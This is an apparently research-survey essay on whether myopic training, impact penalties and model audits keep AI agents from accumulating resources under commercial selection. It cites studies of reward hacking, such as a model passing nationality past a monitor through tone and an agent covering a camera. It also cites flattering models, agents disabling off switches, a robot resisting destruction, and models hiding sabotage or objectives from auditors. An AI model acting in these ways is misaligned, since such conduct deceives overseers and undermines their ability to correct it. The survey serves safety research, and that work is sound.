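Thornley's agent accepts shutdown at any moment, but it will still give up $1 now for $3 later. A myopic agent takes the $1 because it ignores later results. Myopic training should therefore prevent the long-term investing that corrigibility permits.

In reinforcement learning, an agent in state s takes an action a and receives a reward r. Ordinary training favours the action with the highest sum of present and expected later rewards:

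$$\max_a \; r(s_t,a) + \mathrm{E}\left[\gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\right]$$

The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. A myopic objective sets it to zero, which leaves only r(s_t, a).

An agent trained this way would be bad at any work that needs preparation. Suppose an assistant can either write this week's sales report, which is worth 1, or build a template, which is worth 0.5 now and 0.3 in each of the next four weeks. The template is worth 1.7 in total, but a myopic assistant writes the report. MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, corrects this by adding a second reward:

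$$\max_a \; r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a)$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. An overseer who understands why the template is useful can give it an approval of 1.2, and the assistant builds it. All the foresight comes from the overseer, so the agent has no reason to learn a long plan that the overseer would not understand.

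An agent trained with MONA will also miss good strategies that nobody understands in advance. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They do not recommend MONA for today's systems, because developers can probably still detect and patch these systems' reward hacks, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

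### What MONA prevented

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings where an agent can cheat over several steps. MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards, but in ordinary training, rewards from later steps also affected what the agent learned to do in earlier steps.

In the coding task, a language model wrote test cases for a problem and then a program to pass them. It earned rewards for valid, correct tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so that a trivial program could pass. With MONA, it earned less reward but did better on high-quality tests it had not seen.

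In the loan task, a model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then made the loan decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The MONA model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

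In the remaining test, a simple grid world, the agent was supposed to push one block into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a block go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to cover the camera with one block and then push both into the hole for extra reward, but the MONA agent did not.

In a variation of the loan task that is especially relevant to commercial use, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with a measured result. A frozen copy of the model finished the task, and the agent's first step earned approval according to how good the final decision was. The agent was still myopic, but it learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of the summary. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval must depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when the agent carries it out. *Extending MONA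 in Camera Dropbox* (2026) starts from the same problem and describes MONA as approaching ordinary reinforcement learning as approval depends more on outcomes.

A subscription renewal is an outcome of this kind. A company that scored each conversation by later renewals would give up most of MONA's protection. But it could keep renewals out of the reward and still use them to decide which version to build on.

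### The outer loop, step by step

A company releases two or more versions of an assistant, measures how many customers stay with each and how much they pay, and keeps the version that does best. It then trains the next version from that one, often using its conversations as data, and repeats the process. Each training example may cover a single reply, but the company chooses between versions by what customers did over weeks or months.

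*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes such a loop at Meta, where users chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between January 2024 and April 2025, the company built 15 versions of the model behind the characters. During reinforcement learning, the model received part of a conversation and was rewarded only for its next reply. The reward came mainly from a model of human annotators' preferences. To choose some of the other training examples, the researchers also used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

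After each release, Meta compared the new version with the old one for seven days, typically giving each to 10 per cent of users. The tests measured how often people used the characters and how much those people engaged with them. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on both measures. The largest increase in how often people used the characters was 8.8 per cent.

The exception shows that the outer loop adds information that training lacks. The preference model favoured version 12's replies to user prompts over the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, an unusually high rate, but use fell by 2.9 per cent in the live test. Meta treated this as a sign of overfitting to the preference model and trained later versions more cautiously. The study documents a working outer loop around short-sighted training, but its measure of success was engagement, so it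 is not evidence that the characters came to hold more resources.

People do not have to run every step of this selection. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes a system that proposes changes to a recommendation service, collects the results of live tests and builds on the changes that did well. Human experts can block a proposal that puts the whole system at risk, but they do not edit proposals or judge their benefits. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that customers also select, for instance by giving the next job to the instance that completed the last one.

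### Two assistants with the same reward

Suppose a company offers two assistants that earn the same average reward per conversation. For each customer, the plain assistant leaves two scheduled jobs running, such as a weekly report and a price check, and the automating assistant leaves six. These jobs keep using computing power and account permissions after the conversation ends. Cancelling the subscription stops them, so customers of the automating assistant are a little more reluctant to leave. Each month, 92 per cent of them renew, compared with 88 per cent of the plain assistant's customers.

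If each assistant starts with 1,000 customers and gains no new ones, the automating assistant has 135 left after 24 months and the plain one has 47:

$$\left(\frac{0.92}{0.88}\right)^{24} \approx 2.9$$

Customers keep the automating assistant for 12.5 months on average and the plain one for 8.3, so at the same price the automating assistant brings in about 50% more revenue per customer. The company can notice the difference after a single month, because with 1,000 customers each, the gap of four percentage points in monthly cancellation rates is about three times its standard error.

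If the company then moves everyone to the automating assistant, the average customer has six jobs running instead of four. Myopic training doesn't prevent this, since both assistants earn the same reward and neither set up jobs in order to keep customers. MONA's rule about outcomes also holds, because the company never used renewals in training, only to choose which finished assistant to keep.

The same shift can happen without comparing versions. Suppose a single assistant leaves six jobs running for 10 per cent of its customers and two for the rest, with the same renewal rates as before. Every six months, the company trains the next version to imitate conversations with customers who are still subscribed, then deploys it to new customers. Customers with six jobs are more likely to have stayed, so the next version sets up six jobs for 12.7 per cent of its customers. The share reaches 24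 per cent after two years and 48 per cent after four. This does break MONA's rule, because renewals determine which conversations the model learns from, even though each training example is a single conversation.

In both cases, the number of jobs left running per customer stops rising at six unless a new version leaves more. Choosing among a few versions also provides too little information to design a complicated strategy for keeping customers.

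### An outer loop that undid myopia

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how an outer loop affects myopic learners. They used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth, then makes small random changes to the learners' settings.

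The learners played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against their own past selves, cooperating or defecting in each round. Defecting raised a learner's present reward by 0.5, while cooperating raised its next reward by 1. Always defecting earned −0.5 a round, and always cooperating earned 0. The discount factor was zero, so a myopic learner should defect.

Learners trained without an outer loop almost always defected, but learners in large populations with copying often learned to cooperate. Cooperation was more common in larger populations and with more frequent copying.

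The effect appeared even when copying happened after every round and used only the latest reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the round before, so its latest reward already includes the benefit. The same applies to the company's assistants, whose renewals in any month reflect jobs they set up over many earlier months. Even monthly reviews could therefore favour the assistant that leaves more jobs running.

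Even without the outer loop, a zero discount factor did not always make a system behave myopically. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, settled into cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. It estimates the value of each action from past rewards, and those estimates mixed up the benefit of cooperating now with the benefit of having cooperated before.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through several copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation goes to whichever learner comes next. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20 per cent with ten learners and copying after every round. The invented company could do the equivalent by moving customers to a different assistant every month. The automating assistant's jobs would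 then help renew subscriptions credited to the plain one.

Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service where 20 recommenders tried to predict which articles users would click. Their recommendations could change users' interests or drive some users away. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but the audience and its interests also changed faster. The researchers had built the simulation so that such changes would happen, and were testing how much the outer loop would increase them.

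These experiments are direct evidence that an outer loop can undo myopia. Stockpiling also involves giving up reward now for more later. But in the prisoner's dilemma the benefit of cooperating lasts one round, so no learner could accumulate anything.

### Training on what wins customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news events. Another language model played 20 audience members with different personalities, who each chose between two messages. El and Zou trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The audience judged each message only once, so there were no later rewards to plan for.

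Most of the trained models won more often, and most also made more harmful statements, although their instructions told them to stay truthful. In the training variant that used comments, Llama won 55.9 per cent of sales comparisons against its untrained version, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, which won 57.5 per cent of comparisons while the share with disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons.

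Winning and harm are less consistently linked than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Llama's social media posts won slightly more often after training, while disinformation in them fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent with almost no gain in sales, so some of the increase may come from the extra training itself.

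El and Zou's experiment shows that training on commercial success can spread a trait nobody asked for, even when every reward is immediate. MONA cannot prevent single-step reward hacks such as misleading sales pitches. The experiment measured harmful content and audience choices, but its models had no resources to accumulate.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

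A small group of users tried the new version before its release and responded favourably. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. The rollout finished on 25 April. The company began restoring the earlier version on 28 April, and the process took about a day.

Here the loop ran on a real product. Users' approval shaped the training and helped decide the release, and it favoured flattery, which OpenAI had told its models to avoid. OpenAI stopped the loop within days, once it was clear that something was wrong. The episode is not evidence about resource accumulation, because a model does not need more computing power or permissions to flatter users.

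In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would help reduce flattery that users grow tired of. But if the longer measure were renewals, retraining on them would also reward anything that makes a service hard to leave, including the six scheduled jobs.

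### The nearest evidence about resources

The simulated markets of Pilgrim and colleagues come closest to showing growth in resource use. In the market that fined agents for wrong answers, average output rose from 312 to 443 tokens per answer, because agents that wrote out more of their working were more accurate. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between output length and accuracy was 0.82. This correlation was about as strong in the control without selection, so it came from the language model.

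The renewal example relies on the same kind of link. But output in the control also rose, from 310 to 383 tokens. The difference between 443 and 383 was not statistically significant, so selection may not explain the increase. The agents also used these tokens and kept nothing.

A company with an outer loop could run a better test on its own records. It would measure the scheduled jobs, permissions and computing power per customer over several releases, and compare the figures with those for a line of versions it chose at random.

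### Cutting the loop

Myopic training still prevents an assistant from learning from renewals across a long training episode, which could teach it to make cancellation difficult in many small steps. Farquhar and colleagues note that gradient descent generally needs less data than evolutionary selection does. Myopic training therefore removes the faster route to such behaviour and leaves selection, which is slower and can act only on habits the versions already have.

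A developer can also weaken the slower route by keeping commercial outcomes out of training and out of the choice between versions. Suppose the company with two assistants sends half of its new customers to each, regardless of how well each does. The automating assistant still keeps its customers for longer, so its share rises, but only to 60 per cent. The average customer then has 4.4 jobs running instead of 4. If the company sends new customers to each assistant in proportion to the customers it already has, the automating assistant's share reaches 74 per cent after two years and 94 per cent after five, and keeps rising.

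Ignoring commercial results altogether would mean missing some failures. Meta's preference model rated version 12 highly, and only a live test revealed the problem. A compromise is to use renewals only to reject failures. If the company dropped any assistant with a renewal rate below 85 per cent and chose among the rest on other grounds, both assistants would pass and the automating one would gain no advantage. After the flattery episode, OpenAI made a related commitment to block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when user tests looked good.

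Developers can also train on commercial data while controlling which traits the model learns from it. Nie and colleagues tracked features such as length, formatting and emojis in the replies that people preferred, to keep the model from learning them as shortcuts to a high reward. They also limited each character to 3 per cent of the training conversations, however popular it was. The invented company could do the same with scheduled jobs. If 10 per cent of all customers had six jobs but 12.7 per cent of those who remained did, it could drop some conversations from customers with six jobs until their share was back to 10 per cent. The next version would then not inherit the increase, but this works only for traits that someone has thought to count.

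It also works only inside the company that does it. A rival that trains on renewals would keep its customers longer, and could spend the extra income on attracting new ones.

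## Impact penalties when other agents are already taking resources

Myopic training left the six scheduled jobs alone because they played no part in the assistant's reward. An impact penalty would add a cost for changes of this kind. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form of the reward at each step:

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

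Here r is the ordinary task reward, s is the actual state of the world and s′ is the baseline state. The deviation measure d gives the distance between the two states, and the weight β sets the size of the penalty for that distance. The weight has to be high enough to stop the purchasing assistant from buying its supplier, but low enough to let a robot break eggs when its task is to make an omelette. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposes a similar form and caps the task reward, so that no success at the task could outweigh the penalty for an enormous impact.

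### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline is the world as the agent found it. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a grid world where a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so it counts as a change from the starting state. Agents with this baseline and either of the two main deviation measures took the sushi off the belt.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for the meal. But in another test, a belt carries a vase towards a fall and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so after a rescue the agent receives a penalty at every step the vase stays intact. Many of the agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

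The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent receives a penalty for the rescue only once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. Agents with this baseline avoided both mistakes.

Stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole when the comparison is made, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Both research groups that developed the method therefore simulate what would happen if the agent then did nothing. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) compares the simulated worlds at a single later step, so its penalty would miss a scheduled job that started after that step. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later steps, with less weight on distant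 ones.

### Two measures of change

The simplest deviation measure is how hard it has become to return to the baseline. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability avoids this by averaging over every possible state:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\right)$$

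R(x; y) is 1 if the agent is in state y and, in the discounted version, falls towards 0 as y takes more steps to reach from x. The measure counts only losses, so an agent receives no penalty for becoming able to reach more states.

Attainable utility uses goals instead of states:

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \left|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\right|$$

The set 𝓡 contains auxiliary goals unrelated to the task, and V_r(s) is the most the agent could achieve on goal r from state s. The penalty covers gains in these values as well as losses. Turner and colleagues include gains because an agent keeps its abilities by avoiding shutdown, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from disabling the off switch. In their tests, an agent with the full penalty left the switch alone, while one penalised only for losses disabled it. Five randomly generated auxiliary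 goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

Their version, attainable utility preservation, divides the penalty by what the agent could already achieve:

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Q_i(s, a) is the most the agent could achieve on goal i after taking action a, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the weight.

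### A pool of 100 units

Suppose ten agents draw on a pool of 100 units that people could otherwise use. Each agent takes 10, and the others take whatever any one agent leaves. The deviation is the number of units people have lost compared with the baseline.

Under the inaction baseline, each agent compares the actual world with one in which it alone did nothing. The other nine would have taken its 10 units, so people would have had none either way. No agent receives a penalty, even though all 100 units are gone. The stepwise baseline gives the same result. Krakovna and colleagues describe a version of this problem with one agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

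Under the starting-state baseline, people had 100 units and now have none, so each agent is penalized for the loss of all 100. Suppose each unit taken earns a reward of 1 and the penalty weight is 0.5. An agent that takes 10 units then scores 10 − 50 = −40. If it took none, it would score −50, because the others would empty the pool anyway. If it could lock the other nine out and take 10, it would score 10 − 5 = 5. Compared with taking 10 units alongside the others, locking them out raises its score by 45, and taking none lowers it by 10.

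A baseline in which no AI system acted gives the right total. If 20 of the units would have expired unused, people would have had 80, so the agents together deprived them of 80. But to calculate this, each agent has to work out which of the other buyers are AI systems and what people would have done without them. Someone also has to divide the total among the agents. If every agent is penalized for all 80 units, obstruction is profitable again. If each is penalized in proportion to what it took, an agent that takes nothing receives no penalty, and restraint is worthwhile at any penalty weight above 1.25.

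### Whose gains count

An impact penalty based on attainable utility applies to an agent's own gain even if another agent would have taken the resources. Suppose an agent's best score on every auxiliary goal equals the number of resource units it holds. If it has 40 and takes 10 more, it could score 50 instead of 40, so its penalty is λ × 10/40, or a quarter of λ. Relative reachability would not penalize it, because the agent can give its new units away and so still reach every state it could have reached without them.

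Attainable utility doesn't measure what other systems hold, though. An agent that buys 10 units for another assistant has the same abilities afterwards as before, so it receives no penalty for the purchase. The same is true if the agent is about to shut down and leaves the units to its replacement.

### One per cent at a time

The stepwise baseline also moves with the agent. An agent that starts with 10 units and adds 1 per cent at each step has 27 after 100 steps. If its abilities are proportional to its holdings, the penalty for each step is 0.01λ. With λ at 0.67, the default used by Turner and colleagues, the penalties add up to 0.67, while the penalty for a single jump from 10 units to 27 would be 1.14. An agent that needed 27 units for a goal worth 1 would therefore take the 100 small steps rather than the single jump.

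The inaction baseline would penalize the agent for its entire gain at every step, giving it a reason to return the units as soon as it finishes its task. Putting a rescued vase back on the belt is a failure, but a limit on accumulation should encourage the agent to return spare resources. The baseline that works better for vases may therefore work worse for limiting holdings.

The inaction and starting-state baselines normally cover only the agent's own deployment. If a successor inherits 27 units, its baseline includes them. Three successive agents that each grow their holdings by 1 per cent per step for 100 steps turn 10 units into 198, and none is penalised for more than the growth it added. The penalty also excludes the $50,000 allowance in the invented company, because the operator grants it before the agent does anything.

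### Several low-impact systems

Armstrong and Levinstein recognised that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together, and they describe a way to use this deliberately. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and people need two coordinates to aim a laser at it. A single low-impact AI would refuse to help, because deflecting the asteroid would have a large impact. So people run two AIs, each of which considers only the case in which the other is off. In that case, the laser would miss, so supplying one coordinate has little impact. Each AI therefore supplies a different coordinate, and the laser hits the asteroid.

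To prevent unwanted joint effects, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and output of the others. They call this a patch for one problem, without proof that no others remain. In the shared pool, an agent that ignored the other nine would compare 90 remaining units with 100 and be penalized for the 10 it took. But the asteroid scheme uses the same kind of indifference to produce a large combined effect from AIs that each have a small one. If taking a tenth of the pool counts as low impact, ten indifferent agents can each take a tenth and empty it.

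In the simulations in *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026), 90 per cent of the agents had tiny individual effects but jointly produced most of the overall result. Different agents' effects can also coincide. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) analyses 38,452 recorded runs of AI agents on two public benchmarks. External effects such as payments and deletions made up 22 per cent of tool calls, and each agent typically produced few of them. But which effect occurred depended largely on the task, not the agent. When researchers planted an instruction in a shared resource, on average 84 per cent of a varied fleet produced the same effect. Ten purchasing agents that see the same low price might likewise all buy at once.

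### Experiments with joint penalties

In 2020, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* noted that existing work had studied only the side effects of a single agent, and listed the multi-agent case as an open problem. In *Be Considerate* (2021), Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues add other agents' expected rewards to an agent's own, using "caring coefficients" to set how much each one counts. In their example, an agent that has finished with a tool should return it to the shed for others to use. The model assumes that the other agents follow fixed policies, so it doesn't cover agents that adapt or operators who replace their agents.

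*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies robots that cause harm only when they act together, such as several warehouse robots that block a corridor while carrying large shelves. A central monitor calculates a penalty for the joint effect and divides it among the robots according to how much each could have reduced it if the others had behaved the same way. The robots then replan.

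In a trial with two small robots, this lowered the average rate of side-effect encounters from 40.33 to 10.33 per cent. An adapted version of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' method did worse than no penalty, at 46.83 per cent, though that gap is not much larger than the variation in the results. Rustagi and Saisubramanian attribute the worse result to each robot becoming less cautious as the joint penalty shrank. They also ran simulations with up to 100 robots, for which their basic method took between 4 minutes and nearly 3.5 hours, depending on the task.

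The monitor works because one party can observe all the robots and knows what counts as harm. Even then, the robots consider side effects only when choosing among the best ways to complete their tasks, so a robot whose task was to collect units would still collect them. The penalty also grows by less with each added robot, because an eleventh robot hardly makes a blocked corridor worse, but an eleventh buyer of computing power can do as much harm as the tenth.

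The blame formula would also give agents little reason for restraint in the shared pool. Each agent's share of the joint penalty is proportional to the largest possible penalty plus the amount by which that agent alone could have reduced the penalty. If the penalty is the number of units gone and all ten agents take 10, each is penalized for 10. If one takes nothing and the other nine empty the pool, that agent is still penalized for 9.1.

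### Measuring people's power instead

More recent work measures what happens to people. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study AI assistants that help one person and may harm a bystander. An assistant might reserve scarce meeting rooms for a manager, for example, and so make it harder for the rest of the team to meet. They measure empowerment, which is how much a person's actions influence what happens next. The harm to the bystander B is the difference in average empowerment between a reference assistant and the trained one:

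$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{ref}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

In one study, assistants learned to maximise their user's empowerment in grid worlds where boxes could block people's way. The bystander lost empowerment in between 27 and 96 per cent of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. Changing the assistant's objective on the same layouts changed the rate greatly, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm.

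Yang and colleagues argue that measures of reachability can miss such losses, because a state may remain reachable only through someone else's actions. If the ten agents owned all 100 units and gave people whatever they asked for, people could still get everything they wanted, but only while the agents kept agreeing. But Yang and colleagues' comparison replaces one assistant and keeps everything else the same, so if nine other assistants would have reserved the same meeting rooms, the measured harm would again be zero.

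Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose making human power the AI system's objective. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, develop the formulas and point out that attainable utility and reachability measures take the agent's perspective instead of measuring what people can do. In their version, the power of person h and the combined power of everyone are

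$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C_{h,g}^{\,\zeta}, \qquad P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

C is roughly the person's chance of achieving goal g, with less credit for achieving it later. The parameter ζ sets how much the measure favours goals the person can achieve reliably, and ξ sets how much it favours equality between people. Someone who can choose among eight certain outcomes has 3 bits of power, and someone who can choose between two has 1 bit. If ξ is 1, their combined power is 0.68, while two people with four choices each have a combined power of 1, so equalising power raises combined power.

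This objective needs no baseline and would count a loss to people whichever system caused it. But Heitzig and Potham model a single robot. In the shared pool, the other agents would take any units the robot left, so leaving its 10 units would not help people. It could help by taking the units and giving them to people, or by obstructing the other agents. Heitzig and Potham concede that the robot might inadvertently gain more power than the people it helps, for instance through research findings that only it can understand. They also predict that it would usually let people pause it but would prevent them from destroying it, which conflicts with corrigibility.

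### Who sets the weight

Suppose now that the first unit an agent takes earns its operator $10, the second $9, and so on down to $1 for the tenth. The agent's objective subtracts a penalty for each unit, and the agent takes units as long as they earn more than the penalty. The penalty exists only in the objective, so it does not reduce the operator's income.

| Penalty per unit | Units each agent takes | Income per agent | Units ten agents take | Units twenty agents take |
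|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $55 | 100 | 100 (all there are) |
| 3.5 | 7 | $49 | 70 | 100 (all there are) |
| 6.5 | 4 | $34 | 40 | 80 |
| 8.5 | 2 | $19 | 20 | 40 |

An operator who lowers the penalty from 6.5 to 3.5 earns 44 per cent more. In a population of 1,000 agents sharing a pool of 10,000 units, 10 agents with the lower penalty and 990 with the higher one use 4,030 units in total. If the agents with the lower penalty have the same 10 per cent advantage as the 12-unit agents did, they make up half the population after about 48 rounds, when total use reaches 5,500 units. Eventually they make up nearly all of the population and total use approaches 7,000 units, even though every agent has a penalty and acts on it. Operators can create a new variant by changing one number in a settings file, so they could then try a penalty of 1.5.

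The usual advice for setting an impact penalty's weight, λ, is to start with a value so large that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein describe this procedure but warn that one more step might take the AI straight from doing nothing to dangerous behaviour. Turner and colleagues are more optimistic because in their tests a designer could seemingly lower λ until the agent worked and stop there. That may hold for a developer with no rivals, but an operator whose agent already works has a reason to keep lowering λ if a competitor's agent earns more. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes λ in the standard method as fixed for each implementation, which leaves the choice to whoever builds the system.

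*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested language-model agents that did each other favours that could damage the work of an absent team. Adding a penalty for favours that harmed the absent team reduced the rate of harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent among favours designed as traps. But the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5 per cent instead of 77.5, and the success rate of those asking for help fell by the same amount. An operator whose customers were asking for help would have a reason to reduce the penalty. The paper reports that feedback about downstream damage can help agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do them. Selection against a safeguard is weaker when the safeguard reduces success less.

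### One weight for everyone

If a rule required every agent in the ten-agent pool to have a penalty of 6.5 per unit, the agents would take 40 units and leave 60 for people. Operators could not gain by lowering the penalty, so selection on the penalty weight alone would stop, and the agents would no longer use up what others left. A penalty on individual agents can achieve this only if the rule covers every operator. A single exempt agent would take 10 units and earn $55, while the others would earn $34 each.

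Some evidence suggests that agents can settle into such an arrangement. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that stable outcomes always exist when agents include a penalty for power in their objectives. Its two training methods led agents towards lower-power behaviour in small test environments and a cooperative cooking game. The proof, but not the experiments, also covers games in which players' interests conflict, as they do in a market.

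Turner and colleagues' formula divides each gain by what the agent can already do, so the same λ would not penalize every agent equally. If ability is proportional to budget, an assistant with $5,000 receives a penalty of 0.2λ for gaining another $1,000, while one with $50,000 receives only 0.02λ. A rule shared by all agents would have to set a fixed penalty per unit of resource and count what an agent passes to other systems as well as what it keeps.

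Even then, the penalty would not account for growth in the number of agents. Operators decide whether to deploy another agent, and no agent's penalty includes that decision. At 6.5 per unit, 10 agents take 40 units, 20 take 80, and 25 empty the pool, because the penalty per unit stays the same however many agents there are. To hold 20 agents to 40 units, someone would have to count the agents, set a limit on the total, and raise the penalty to 8.5.

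## Audits of single models and traits stored outside the weights

An operator can lower an agent's penalty from 6.5 to 3.5 per unit by editing one line in a settings file, without changing the model. Auditors who examined the model would reach the same verdict before and after the edit. An audit only helps people decide whether to release a system, whereas the other three safeguards change how it behaves.

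### How auditors look for a hidden goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic tested its auditing methods with a game. Researchers trained a language model to pursue an objective, a form of reward hacking, and to conceal it. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the objective.

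People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that can play it repeatedly. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. It found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, partly because it tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the figure rose to 42 per cent. The training-data search and the interpretability tools were key to finding the objective, so auditors who can only talk to a model would probably do worse. The researchers also developed the agent on this same game, so the results may overstate how well it would do on others.

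Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained the models not to confess. An investigating agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right. With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. With the best additional tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, it succeeded in 58 per cent.

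Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the success rate ranged from 51 per cent for the easiest models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, to 22 per cent for the hardest, which had learned from example conversations. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a tool that found between 83 and 91 per cent of the hidden behaviours, but its tests covered only the models trained on documents.

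Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless versions. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher then classified all five models correctly within a two-hour limit. The agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs, because its summaries of thousands of conversations left out the evidence from single ones. The researcher found the other two by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

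Audits therefore miss a good deal, even when the auditors know there may be something to find. None of the 14 behaviours in *AuditBench* is about gathering resources. The nearest is a hidden goal of getting users attached to the model, which might well affect renewals. A perfect audit would find that goal, but it would find nothing in a model that simply runs on a larger budget.

### Where a deployed system can keep a trait

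A deployed system can store traits in several places, and the weights that auditors examine are only one of them. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a model without changing the model itself. Sheshadri and colleagues planted their behaviours with adapters, so an audit of the original Llama model could not have detected them.

| Carrier | Does it vary between deployments? | How does a successor get it? | Does an audit of the model cover it? |
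|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Little, since thousands of deployments can share a model | Exact copy | Yes |
| Adapter | Yes, wherever someone has trained one | Exact copy | Only if the auditors load it |
| System prompt | Yes | Exact copy, unless someone rewords it | No, auditors usually write their own |
| Memory files | Yes, and they change during use | Copy or summary | No |
| Tools and permissions | Yes | Copied with the settings | Only in simulated form |
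| Accounts and contracts | Yes | Transfer to one successor | No |
| Arrangement of several agents | Yes | Copied with the workflow | No |
| The firm around them | Yes | Loose imitation by other firms | No |

Audits best cover the traits stored in a model's weights, which are also the traits that vary least between assistants. If 4,000 assistants share a model, one good audit covers the weights of all of them. But when managers compare those assistants at a quarterly review, they are choosing only between traits stored outside the weights, which the audit did not cover.

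The traits near the bottom of the table are harder to treat as properties of an AI system. A contract with a cloud provider and the practice of replacing assistants every quarter both belong to a firm, but they affect how many resources the next assistant will direct. A rival firm can copy the practice by hiring one of the first firm's managers.

### Farms that kept their model and lost their rules

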